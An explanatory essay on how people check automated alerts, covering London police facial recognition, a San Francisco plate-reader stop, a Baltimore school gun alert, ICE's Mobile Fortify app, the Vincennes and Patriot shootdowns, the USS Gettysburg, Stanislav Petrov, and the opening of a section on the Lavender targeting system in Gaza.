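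There is good evidence that raising the threshold reduced false alerts. The force set it at 0.6 until June 2024 and has used 0.64 since 25 July 2024. Between January and 10 September 2024, mostly at the lower setting, 2.1% of alerts were false. None of the 453 alerts during the rest of the year was false. At the earlier rate, nine or ten of them should have been, and the chance of none was less than one in 10,000. The improvement was almost certainly real, although new watchlist rules introduced in September may have helped.

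The evidence for the officer's check is weaker. Police had no contact with the person in four of the 12 false alerts between 1 January and 10 October 2025. Comparing the photographs therefore prevented contact in at most a third of these cases, and perhaps fewer, since officers may have lost someone in a crowd. The volunteers in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment rejected most false matches, but they only had to say whether two photographs matched. A London officer who is unsure will usually go and ask, so some of the other eight contacts may have begun because the officer was unsure. In those cases the officer checks the match mainly by talking to the person, so an innocent person still has to answer questions.

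### Errors per face and errors per alert

The Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, the period covered by its latest annual report, and reported a false alert rate of 0.0003%, or 10 false alerts. It made 962 arrests, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). No 2026 edition of the annual report had appeared by November 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

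The 0.0003% is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. It is a passer-by's risk of triggering a false alert, about one in 300,000. An officer responding to an alert needs to know what share of alerts are false. If each of the 962 arrests followed a correct alert, there were at least 972 alerts, and no more than about 1% of them were false. The true share was probably lower, since officers do not arrest everyone they correctly identify. An officer in London therefore has good reason to take an alert seriously, but the risk that it is wrong could be around 3,000 times the published rate.

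Two trials of live facial recognition had nearly identical error rates per face, but only one led to arrests. Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, scanned 470,000 faces and led to arrests, with one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations between February and July 2026. Their trial produced only one alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

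| Deployment | Faces scanned per false alert | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, January to 10 September 2024 | 33,435 | 2.1% |
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | about 300,000 | 1% at most |
| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | more than 500,000 | 100% |

The railway trial was the most accurate of the three by the measure the Met publishes. One alert is too few to estimate what share of alerts are false, but we would expect that share to be high wherever few of the people passing the cameras are wanted.

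The rate of false alerts per face also rises with the length of the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Met's software at the old threshold of 0.6. It found one false alert per 60,000 faces with 1,000 people on the watchlist, and ten times as many, one per 6,000 faces, with 10,000 people.

Eight of the 10 false alerts in the annual report involved Black people. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that any demographic imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on the proportion of people scanned who were Black. If half were Black, chance alone would produce eight or more such alerts out of 10 about 5% of the time, which is borderline. If 30% were Black, that would happen less than 0.2% of the time. Even a real imbalance would not prove that the software is worse at telling Black people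 apart, because a Black man has more chances to resemble someone on a watchlist that contains many Black men.

### Shaun Thompson and the High Court

On 23 February 2024, the cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson with his brother, and police stopped him. Thompson, who is Black, volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people out of crime. A court had issued a warrant for his brother for breaching bail after he was accused of causing Thompson grievous bodily harm.

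The officers doubted that Thompson was the wanted man, but they questioned him anyway and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They ended the stop after he showed them a photo of his passport on his phone and they checked his brother's record on the national police computer.

The software had detected a real family resemblance between the brothers. The higher threshold that the Met adopted that summer would have prevented the alert only if the match had scored between 0.6 and 0.64. The human check partly worked, since the officers noticed that something was wrong, but Thompson still had to prove his identity.

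Thompson sued in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, director of the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch. The Met replaced its policy in September and agreed in December to pay Thompson a settlement, which ended the part of the case about his stop. In the rest of the case, Thompson and Carlo argued that the new policy gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras, and so breached the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2020 the Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police because its rules did not make clear who could go on a watchlist or where officers could use the cameras.

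Much of the evidence concerned how much of London the cameras could cover. A professor working for the claimants estimated that police could use them on 62% of the city's roads and paths, because those lay within a crime hotspot or on a route to one. The Met said the usable part of its hotspots covered 7.6% of London. The judges considered the professor's figures irrelevant, because a policy can cover a large area without letting officers act arbitrarily. They dismissed the claim in April 2026, finding that the policy set clear enough limits on where and why police could use the cameras and whom they could put on watchlists.

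Rowley called the judgment an "important victory for public safety", but the judges had stressed that they were not assessing the merits of the technology. The claimants had not asked them whether its benefits justified the intrusion. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow claim left significant questions unanswered, and Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues also emphasise that the issues were limited. The judges did not have to decide whether officers who doubted a match should have threatened Thompson with arrest.

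### A misread number plate in San Francisco

In March 2009 a plate reader in San Francisco misread the number on Denise Green's car. The photograph it took was too dark and blurred to read, according to Computerworld's *License reader lawsuit can be heard, appeals court rules*, and the officer operating the reader did not check the number by eye. He radioed a description of the car and the wrong number to a dispatcher, who confirmed that the number belonged to a stolen vehicle.

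The dispatcher's reply sounded like a second confirmation but added almost no evidence. The plate reader had flagged the number because it matched a record of a stolen vehicle, and anyone who looked up that number would find the same record, whether or not it was the number on Green's car. The likelihood ratio of the reply was therefore close to 1. An officer could have found the mistake by reading the car's plate.

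The type of vehicle should also have raised doubts, since the stolen vehicle was a grey truck and Green was driving a burgundy Lexus, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco*. The police had no formal policy requiring the camera's operator to verify a reading, so the operator could assume that the officer who stopped the car would read the plate, and that officer could assume that the operator already had.

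Sergeant Ja Han Kim stopped Green without checking the plate, and the police treated it as a "high-risk" stop. Several officers pointed guns at her, handcuffed her and forced her to her knees. They held her for up to 20 minutes and let her go only after running her actual plate number, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Green v. City & Cnty. of San Francisco* (2014). As many as six officers took part, and Green, who was 47, obeyed them, according to Willamette Law Online's *Green v. City & Cnty. of San Francisco* (2014).

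Green sued the city, its police department and Kim. A trial judge ruled against her without a trial, reasoning that the officers had made a "good faith, reasonable mistake" (Techdirt, *Another Bogus Hit From A License Plate Reader*, 2014). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that ruling in May 2014. Both sides accepted that plate readers sometimes produce false hits. The appeal judges held that a rational jury could find for Green on all three of her claims: wrongful detention, false arrest and excessive force. They did not themselves find the police liable.

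The excessive force claim would have mattered even if the plate reader had been right. A correct reading would have shown that the car was stolen, but not that the driver was armed or dangerous. In *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (2024), the Ninth Circuit treated Green's case as part of the clearly established law that officers can be liable for a high-risk stop based only on reasonable suspicion. An alert may therefore justify pulling a car over but not pointing guns at the driver. London's policy similarly distinguishes between speaking to someone and arresting them.

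### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The county's schools use software from Omnilert to search footage from thousands of cameras for possible guns. Unlike the other three systems, the software looks for a type of object rather than a particular person or vehicle.

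The software flagged Allen at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety managers and a safety official from the county police had reviewed and cancelled the alert, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025). Under the county's procedure, nobody takes further action on a cancelled alert. Other staff receive alerts and cancellations, but only for their information.

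One of those recipients was the school's principal, who opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated what happened next, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings in detail. The investigators wrote that zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal tried to contact the safety staff and, at 7:17, reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, the officer called the local police station.

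The first patrol officer reached the school at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Allen told WMAR that about eight police cars arrived and officers got out with guns pointed at him (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*). They handcuffed him behind his back and detained other students at gunpoint, according to Public Justice (2025), an advocacy group. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police said they had cleared the school grounds.

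There was enough time to stop the response. The principal had 11 minutes to notice the cancellation before speaking to the school's officer, and the police arrived six minutes after that. But once the principal had reported the alert, people passed it on to one another, while the cancellation stayed in Omnilert's messages. They also stated the claim with more certainty as they passed it on, as the FBI had in its summaries of its meeting with the Spanish police. The software had flagged a possible gun, but the officers who arrived were looking for a person with a weapon.

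Some people in the police department could have corrected this. A safety official from the department had helped cancel the alert, and 10 of the 15 people notified worked there. This didn't help Allen, because the officers who came to the school were acting on the call to their station.

Sending an alert to so many people makes it more likely that somebody will miss the correction. If each of the 15 recipients had an independent 95% chance of noticing a cancellation in time, the chance that all of them noticed would be about 46%. The Inspector General recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts. Investigators also wanted staff to use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everyone would see alerts in the same format, and recommended training executive staff and the police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations. Investigators had heard that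 administrators were trained before the system went live, but could not verify this because nobody provided attendance records.

School officials and Omnilert said the technology had worked as intended, according to an earlier article in The Baltimore Banner. The company's spokesperson said that lighting and other problems with the image had made the bag look like a gun. The Inspector General said instead that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand.

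Omnilert's defence is reasonable for the detector. A detector that never raised a false alarm would probably miss some real guns, and reviewers corrected this mistake within two minutes. The defence is less convincing for the whole system, which also has to tell people that an alert is over.

The principal's decision is harder to judge. Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police, so this one was very likely to be harmless. But even a small chance that a pupil has a gun can justify a quick call. The principal could have called and told the officer that the safety staff had not yet confirmed the alert, which might have led someone to check with the staff.

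Allen's family believes that race played a part. The Inspector General found no bias in the software, reasoning that it does not consider race or gender. But software can make more mistakes about one group without using race as an input. To check for bias, investigators would need to compare the rates of false alerts for different groups of students. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also questioned whether the principal would have reported a group of white students, which testing the software could not answer.

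### Mobile Fortify and the "definitive" match

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the main US agency for arresting and deporting immigrants, uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people its officers encounter. An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches about 200 million images. It can then display the person's name, date of birth, nationality and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*. ICE does not let people refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens, according to 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*.

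ICE has reportedly given a match far more weight than London's police do. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, is quoted by Jay Stanley, an analyst at the ACLU, as saying that ICE officials told the committee an apparent match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer could ignore a birth certificate indicating American citizenship. This is Thompson's account of what officials said, not the text of an ICE rule.

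A match could settle someone's status only if the face and the record belonged to the same person and the record was correct and up to date. Comparing faces can help only with the first condition. For example, a correct match might lead to an old record of someone who has since become a citizen. If a citizen has no photograph in the databases, any name the app returns will be wrong.

A conflict between a birth certificate and the app's match is a reason to investigate further. ICE could fairly answer that a birth certificate usually has no photograph, so the person carrying it may have borrowed it. But fingerprints would often resolve the conflict, and the app can take them. A government privacy document from February 2025, summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, describes a process in which officers can scan fingerprints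 if the face search finds no match. Under that process, people whom the app has matched with the wrong record may not get a second test, though they need it most.

During an immigration raid in Oregon, officers used ICE's facial recognition app to scan a woman's face twice while she was in custody, and the app returned two different names, both wrong. An official from Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which also uses the app, described this in testimony that 404 Media obtained and reported in *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*.

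The Biggish's *DHS facial recognition app scans citizens without consent, lacks identity verification capability* gives a fuller, second-hand summary of the testimony. The woman was in handcuffs, and the agent repositioned her head between the scans. The first result was a "maybe" and the second a "possible" match, and the agent testified that he did not know which was correct. Agents detained her anyway because of the possible match, because she spoke Spanish, and because she was among people they suspected of not being citizens.

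The second scan gave a different name from the first, so it was clear that at least one result was wrong before anyone knew the woman's real name. The agent could also have taken the conflict as a warning that she might not be in the database at all, as with the disagreements in Pangelinan and colleagues' experiment. Her language and her companions gave no indication of which record was hers, if either was.

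This case doesn't show how often the app is wrong. Illinois and Chicago allege in a federal lawsuit that agents have used it more than 100,000 times, according to The Biggish. If one scan in 1,000 produced a wrong name, that would mean about 100 misidentifications, but the real rate could be much higher or lower.

CBP also made a version for local police forces that help ICE enforce immigration law. It is unclear which forces, if any, have used it, and it is no longer in Google's app store. According to Just Futures Law's *Mobile Fortify* (2026), this version reportedly gives officers no detailed information about the person they scanned and only tells them to release the person or contact ICE. An officer given only that instruction has no name or record to compare with the person, so he is unlikely to notice a false match.

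## Warnings of attack: the Vincennes, the Patriot batteries and Stanislav Petrov

Police officers who doubt an alert can usually stop the person and ask questions. The crew of a warship or missile battery may see an approaching aircraft only as a symbol on a screen, and if they wait to identify it, it may get close enough to attack. They also have far less time to decide than officers who prepare strikes on ground targets.

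Warships and missile batteries identify aircraft partly through a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The ship or battery sends a radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code in one of several modes. Modes 1 and 2 are military, Mode 3 is both civilian and military, and Mode 4 is encrypted so that an enemy cannot easily imitate it. A Mode 4 reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may have failed or the ship or battery may have sent the wrong kind of signal.

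### How an airliner acquired a fighter's code

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation and reported his findings in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team could compare the crew's memories with recordings from Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons system.

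The airliner's transponder sent the same Mode 3 code throughout the flight, but soon after take-off the sailor who identified aircraft saw a Mode 2 reply, code 1100, on his console. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14 fighters used that code, so he announced a possible F-14. He had also checked the airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late and matched no departure on it.

The Mode 2 reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The sailor selected the airliner on his console as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Selecting it also set a "range gate", the area from which the console accepted replies. The symbol on his screen followed the airliner, but the gate stayed near Bandar Abbas because an operator had to move it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry radio signals unusually far, so an aircraft parked at the airfield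 could have answered.

Aegis never recorded a Mode 2 code for the airliner. The console could display a reply without linking it to any aircraft the radar was tracking, and the sailor made the link himself. A colleague, the tactical information coordinator, then questioned the aircraft again and received only a Mode 3 reply. This should have weakened the identification, but the coordinator reported an F-14 to other ships, and another operator labelled the aircraft "F-14" on the large screen used by the captain, Will Rogers. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard.

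### A climb that the crew reported as a descent

Rogers told his superiors that he would fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away unless it turned back. He did not fire at that point, apparently because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. At about 15 miles, the coordinator began to report that it was losing altitude, as an attacking fighter might.

The airliner was still climbing. Aegis recorded it at about 11,000 feet when it was 15 miles away, 12,950 feet when the first missile left the ship, and 13,500 feet when the missiles hit. The coordinator's console would have displayed the correct altitude. Rogers turned the firing key 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, and about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat.

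Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist how the crew could have misread the altitude. Based on their advice, he suggested that the coordinator had experienced scenario fulfilment, in which a person unconsciously distorts information to fit an event they already expect. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and the crew had just heard this aircraft identified as an F-14. Scenario fulfilment resembles confirmation bias, but it can lead a person to misread a plain number as well as give it too little weight.

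The theory is plausible but hard to test, and the specialists arrived after the hearings had closed. Fogarty also offered simpler explanations. The coordinator may have read out the aircraft's distance, which was falling, and his listeners may have mistaken it for altitude. Or he may have confused the two numbers on his console.

The ship's recordings suggest another possible cause, which is that the crew may have read a different aircraft's data as the airliner's. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then changed it to 4131 to match the number used by a nearby frigate, USS Sides. A British warship later used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. Someone on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen an altitude of 11,900 feet and a speed of 448 knots. One sailor later remembered the airliner at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away,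 although Aegis recorded it at 8,400 feet. The ship's report after the shootdown gave a speed of 445 knots, although the airliner had been flying at about 385.

Anyone who read the other aircraft's altitude and then the airliner's would have seen what looked like a descent. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in which two aircraft shared the number 4131, but someone could still have used the old number by mistake. The altitudes fit that explanation well enough to make it a serious possibility, but they don't establish whether the coordinator or anyone else saw them.

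Some people remembered a real descent but were wrong about when it happened. One supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had seen its altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when it was falling into the sea.

The crew of the Sides had also heard the Vincennes report an F-14, but several of them noticed that the aircraft was climbing, and one officer judged that it was not a threat. So the label alone did not make everyone misread the altitude. However, the aircraft was not heading for the Sides, and its crew were under less pressure.

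### What the captain's evidence was worth

Rogers later listed 16 considerations behind his decision. Some, such as the recent arrival of the F-14s, concerned the general danger. Most of the signs from the aircraft itself were false or about as likely to come from an airliner as from a fighter.

| What Rogers believed or observed | Why it was weak evidence |
|---|---|
| It had replied with an F-14's code | The reply probably came from an aircraft on the ground |
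| It was descending | It was climbing |
| It was heading for the ship | The Vincennes was a mile from the centre line of the airway to Dubai |
| It ignored warnings | The pilot was probably too busy to monitor the civilian distress frequency |
| It was away from the centre of the airway | It was 3.4 miles from the centre of an airway 20 miles wide |
| It emitted no radar signals | The ship would have had difficulty detecting an airliner's radar at that angle |

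Some of the warnings repeated the mistaken identification. They went out on a military frequency and addressed an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14". Those on the civilian frequency addressed an unidentified aircraft and gave details such as its course and speed. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, the International Civil Aviation Organization criticised the Navy for using the wrong frequency and addressing an F-14 that did not exist. The transcripts support this criticism for the military warnings but not for the civilian ones. Fogarty accepted that the Navy's standard wording did not make clear which aircraft a ship was calling.

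Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the F-14 identification had not been critical. Without it, he wrote, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, much of the problem lay in the instructions that told ships in the region to classify every track from Iran as an assumed enemy, although more than 1,000 commercial flights a week used the Gulf. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, said he would have those instructions corrected.

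The identification probably mattered more than Crowe acknowledged, because it also influenced people who could not see the ship's screens. Rogers's superior agreed to the attack partly because the Vincennes's crew had told him the aircraft was an F-14, and he could not check this.

Crowe and Crist also disagreed about how much the reports that the aircraft was descending affected Rogers's decision to fire. Crowe thought they were unlikely to have been decisive, while Crist thought they might have been "pivotal". Crist blamed Rogers's main adviser on air defence for passing on the reports without checking the altitude on his own console. Rogers had already held fire at 20 miles, which suggests that he was still undecided and supports Crist's view. But the aircraft was also getting closer, and Rogers might have fired at about the same time without hearing that it was descending.

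### Criticism of the official account

The Pentagon's first public account contained errors that made the shootdown easier to defend. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing at 400 to 475 miles per hour inside the corridor.

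Critics have also disputed how the battle began. Crowe said Iran bore the main responsibility because its boats had started the fight and it had let an airliner fly into it. But the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters, according to Wikipedia's *Iran Air Flight 655*. David Carlson, who commanded the Sides, argued in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* in 1989 that the Vincennes had been too aggressive. If its captain chose to pursue the gunboats, he was partly responsible for having little time to study the approaching aircraft. Time pressure would then be a weaker excuse for the crew's misreading of the altitude, though this criticism doesn't explain how they misread it.

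Nobody in the Navy faced disciplinary action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. One person had received an administrative censure, but the Secretary of Defense ordered it withdrawn in a memorandum released with the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

Time summed up the leaked findings in the title of its article, *Blaming Men, Not Machines*. Fogarty said that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. In that respect, the case is nearly the opposite of automation bias, because the crew acted against correct information from the machine.

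The machine's design still made the crew's mistakes easier to make. The large screens could not show altitude, so Rogers had to rely on what people told him. The range gate also did not follow the aircraft an operator had selected. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look at fixing both problems. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, a change that might have corrected the coordinator's reports before Rogers fired.

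### A Tornado classified as a missile

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot system itself had misclassified the aircraft. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

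The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radar transmissions, so the battery's radar would have been the target. The Patriot computer identified these missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles around the world. The Tornado met these criteria when it began descending towards its base. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

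The Tornado had two ways to identify itself, and both failed. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted signal, was working, but the Tornado did not reply. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely in the power supply. Ground staff had tested the transponder before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches during the flight, but some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit.

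All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The inquiry thought poor communications might have made it harder for the battery to receive them. It considered the missing codes a contributory factor, although loading them would not have helped if the power failure had disabled every mode on the Tornado.

The crew sent an IFF signal before firing and received no answer. The computer had already used an earlier lack of reply to classify the aircraft. A broken transponder would fail to reply both times, so the second failure added little evidence. The San Francisco dispatcher's check was weak for the same reason.

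The crew had about one minute to decide. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had really been a missile.

Other units might have corrected the mistake, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could contact headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they had limited information about friendly aircraft in the area. A press report in the AI Incident Database described them as inexperienced. The British inquiry said they were fully trained, but that their training had focused on general types of threat and not on recognising false alarms. Both descriptions can be true,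 because a crew can complete their training without practising how to recognise a false alarm.

### Few missiles among thousands of flights

The British ministry attributed the accident to "unique circumstances", according to FlightGlobal (2004). Some were unusual, but on 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In March, an American F-16 pilot had also fired on a Patriot radar after his equipment indicated that a missile radar was tracking him.

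The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined these incidents in a 2005 report on Patriot's performance. It blamed poor combat identification, including the unreliability of Mode 4, and weak communication between units. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack better than the war in Iraq, where Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles and coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

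Missiles were so rare compared with flights that even if the software was very accurate, a large share of its warnings could be false. If it mistook one flight in 5,000 for a missile, 41,000 flights would produce about eight false warnings, nearly as many as there were missiles. This error rate is an assumption, and most flights did not pass close to a battery. But a crew that trained on exercises full of enemy missiles would learn to expect warnings to be right much more often than they were in Iraq.

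The board recommended giving operators more control. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for many years, doubted that this would be enough. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that the Army had automated the system without working out what its operators would still need to do, then trained them in routine drills. Operators could watch the system for long periods with little to do, then have seconds to decide whether it was wrong.

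Hawley's argument shows why requiring a person to approve an attack is not enough. The Patriot crew approved their attack, but they had little training in spotting false classifications and little information from other units, so extra control would have helped only if they had known when to use it.

### The USS Gettysburg, December 2024

A crew can also misidentify a threat because it believes a broken identification system is working. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the armed group in Yemen that US forces were fighting. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile hit it, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet,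 according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

Two weeks later, the naval analyst Steven Wills compared the shootdown with the Vincennes case in an interview with the American Homefront Project (2025), saying that what appears on a screen can be deceptive. On the Vincennes, Aegis had the right data and the crew reported it wrongly, but the Navy's investigation of the later shootdown, released in December 2025, found that the Gettysburg's IFF equipment had failed repeatedly during the voyage. It sometimes showed outdated information or failed to link replies with aircraft. The operators on duty did not know that it was not working.

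This made the lack of a friendly reply much weaker evidence than they thought. Suppose that a working system receives a reply from 99% of friendly jets. A missile never replies, so silence is 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet, a likelihood ratio of 100. If faults hide half of the replies, about half of friendly jets also appear silent and the ratio falls to 2, even though the screen would look the same with or without the faults.

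The crew's other ways of locating the jets also had problems. Link 16, the network American ships and aircraft use to share their positions, was down for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead had equipment trouble. Observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had returned to the carrier. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), someone had tagged the two jets as "unknown", and investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

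Investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information he had, and that people at several levels could have prevented the attack. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that they also found the crew had relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Sailors had failed to notice warning signs or raise concerns forcefully. The crew's reliance on the technology is close to automation bias, although they could not have properly allowed for faults that nobody had told them about.

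The Gettysburg and the carrier had little practice working together. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and took no part in planning that night's strikes. Someone who knew the flight plan better might have questioned whether every jet had landed.

After the first missile, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer supervising the group's operations took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire. A faster order might not have saved the second jet, because the ship fired both missiles within about a minute. But the crew had also targeted a third jet, and the delay left time for another mistake.

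The Navy relieved the captain, Justin Hodges, in January 2025. It also found that the software problem affecting IFF was not confined to the Gettysburg or even to cruisers, so replacing him would have left the same technical risk on other ships. Officials told The War Zone that they had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters supporting the US operation against Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time and that the cause was under investigation.

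Jennings (2026), in *Update*, noted that neither CENTCOM nor the Kuwaiti defence ministry initially said which unit had fired or where. They also did not say whether a computer had misclassified the jets, an IFF signal had failed, or a person had made the mistake without relying on either. As in the loss of the Tornado, allied air defences shot down friendly aircraft over Kuwait, but this similarity is not evidence that the two incidents had the same cause.

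### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Later accounts attribute the warning to sunlight reflecting off high clouds into the satellites' sensors.

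Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report it to commanders, who would have had only minutes to decide what to do. He did not control any nuclear weapons. Tension was high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

Petrov explained his reasoning to David Hoffman of *The Washington Post* in 1999. He had learned to expect an American attack to be massive, because a small one would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he recalled thinking. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new.

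Petrov's argument amounts to a likelihood ratio. If one real attack in 100 would begin with five missiles or fewer, and one malfunction in five would produce a warning of that size, then such a warning is 20 times as likely in a malfunction as in a real attack. These figures are illustrative, and the argument depends on correctly predicting how an enemy would attack. It would have failed if the United States had fired a few missiles to disable the Soviet leadership before a larger attack, or if somebody had launched a few without authority.

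Petrov also noted that Soviet ground radars had detected nothing. The radars were a valuable independent check because clouds that confused a satellite would not affect them. But ground radars cannot detect missiles beyond the horizon, so they would have detected nothing in the first few minutes of a real attack either. The lack of a radar detection became strong evidence only once any missiles should have come into view. Petrov made his judgement before then, which is why the size of the reported attack mattered so much.

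Petrov later told the BBC that he had never been completely sure, and put the odds that the warning was real at about 50-50. The computer had rated the warning's reliability as "highest". Like the "93% match" in Robert Dillon's case, that rating was not a probability, and it could not reveal a fault that affected the satellite's view of the launch site.

Most of what we know about Petrov's thinking comes from interviews he gave many years later, after he knew the warning was false. People who know how a decision turned out can remember their reasons as clearer than they were, and the crew of the Vincennes misremembered numbers within weeks. The false alarm itself is better supported, because Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded Soviet missile defence, described it publicly in the 1990s.

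Even if Petrov had reported an attack, war might not have followed. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a decision to retaliate required confirmation from several systems, so other people might have rejected the warning. The mission had an interest in making Russian nuclear forces look safe, but its point is reasonable, because the ground radars would still have found nothing. Petrov certainly kept his superiors from receiving the satellite warning as a confirmed attack while they waited for other evidence.

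## Target lists in Gaza and Iran

The captain of the Vincennes had less than four minutes to judge an aircraft flying towards his ship. Officers who draw up lists of people and buildings to bomb have much more opportunity to check, because they usually have days and their records may go back years. Accounts from inside the Israeli and American militaries suggest that officers checked poorly in Gaza, and again before a strike on an Iranian school in February 2026.

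### What intelligence officers said about Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. He based his account on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

According to these officers, developers trained Lavender on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system looked for similar characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and rated each person from 1 to 100. Abraham also cited a book in which the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit suggested characteristics that such a system could use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones often.

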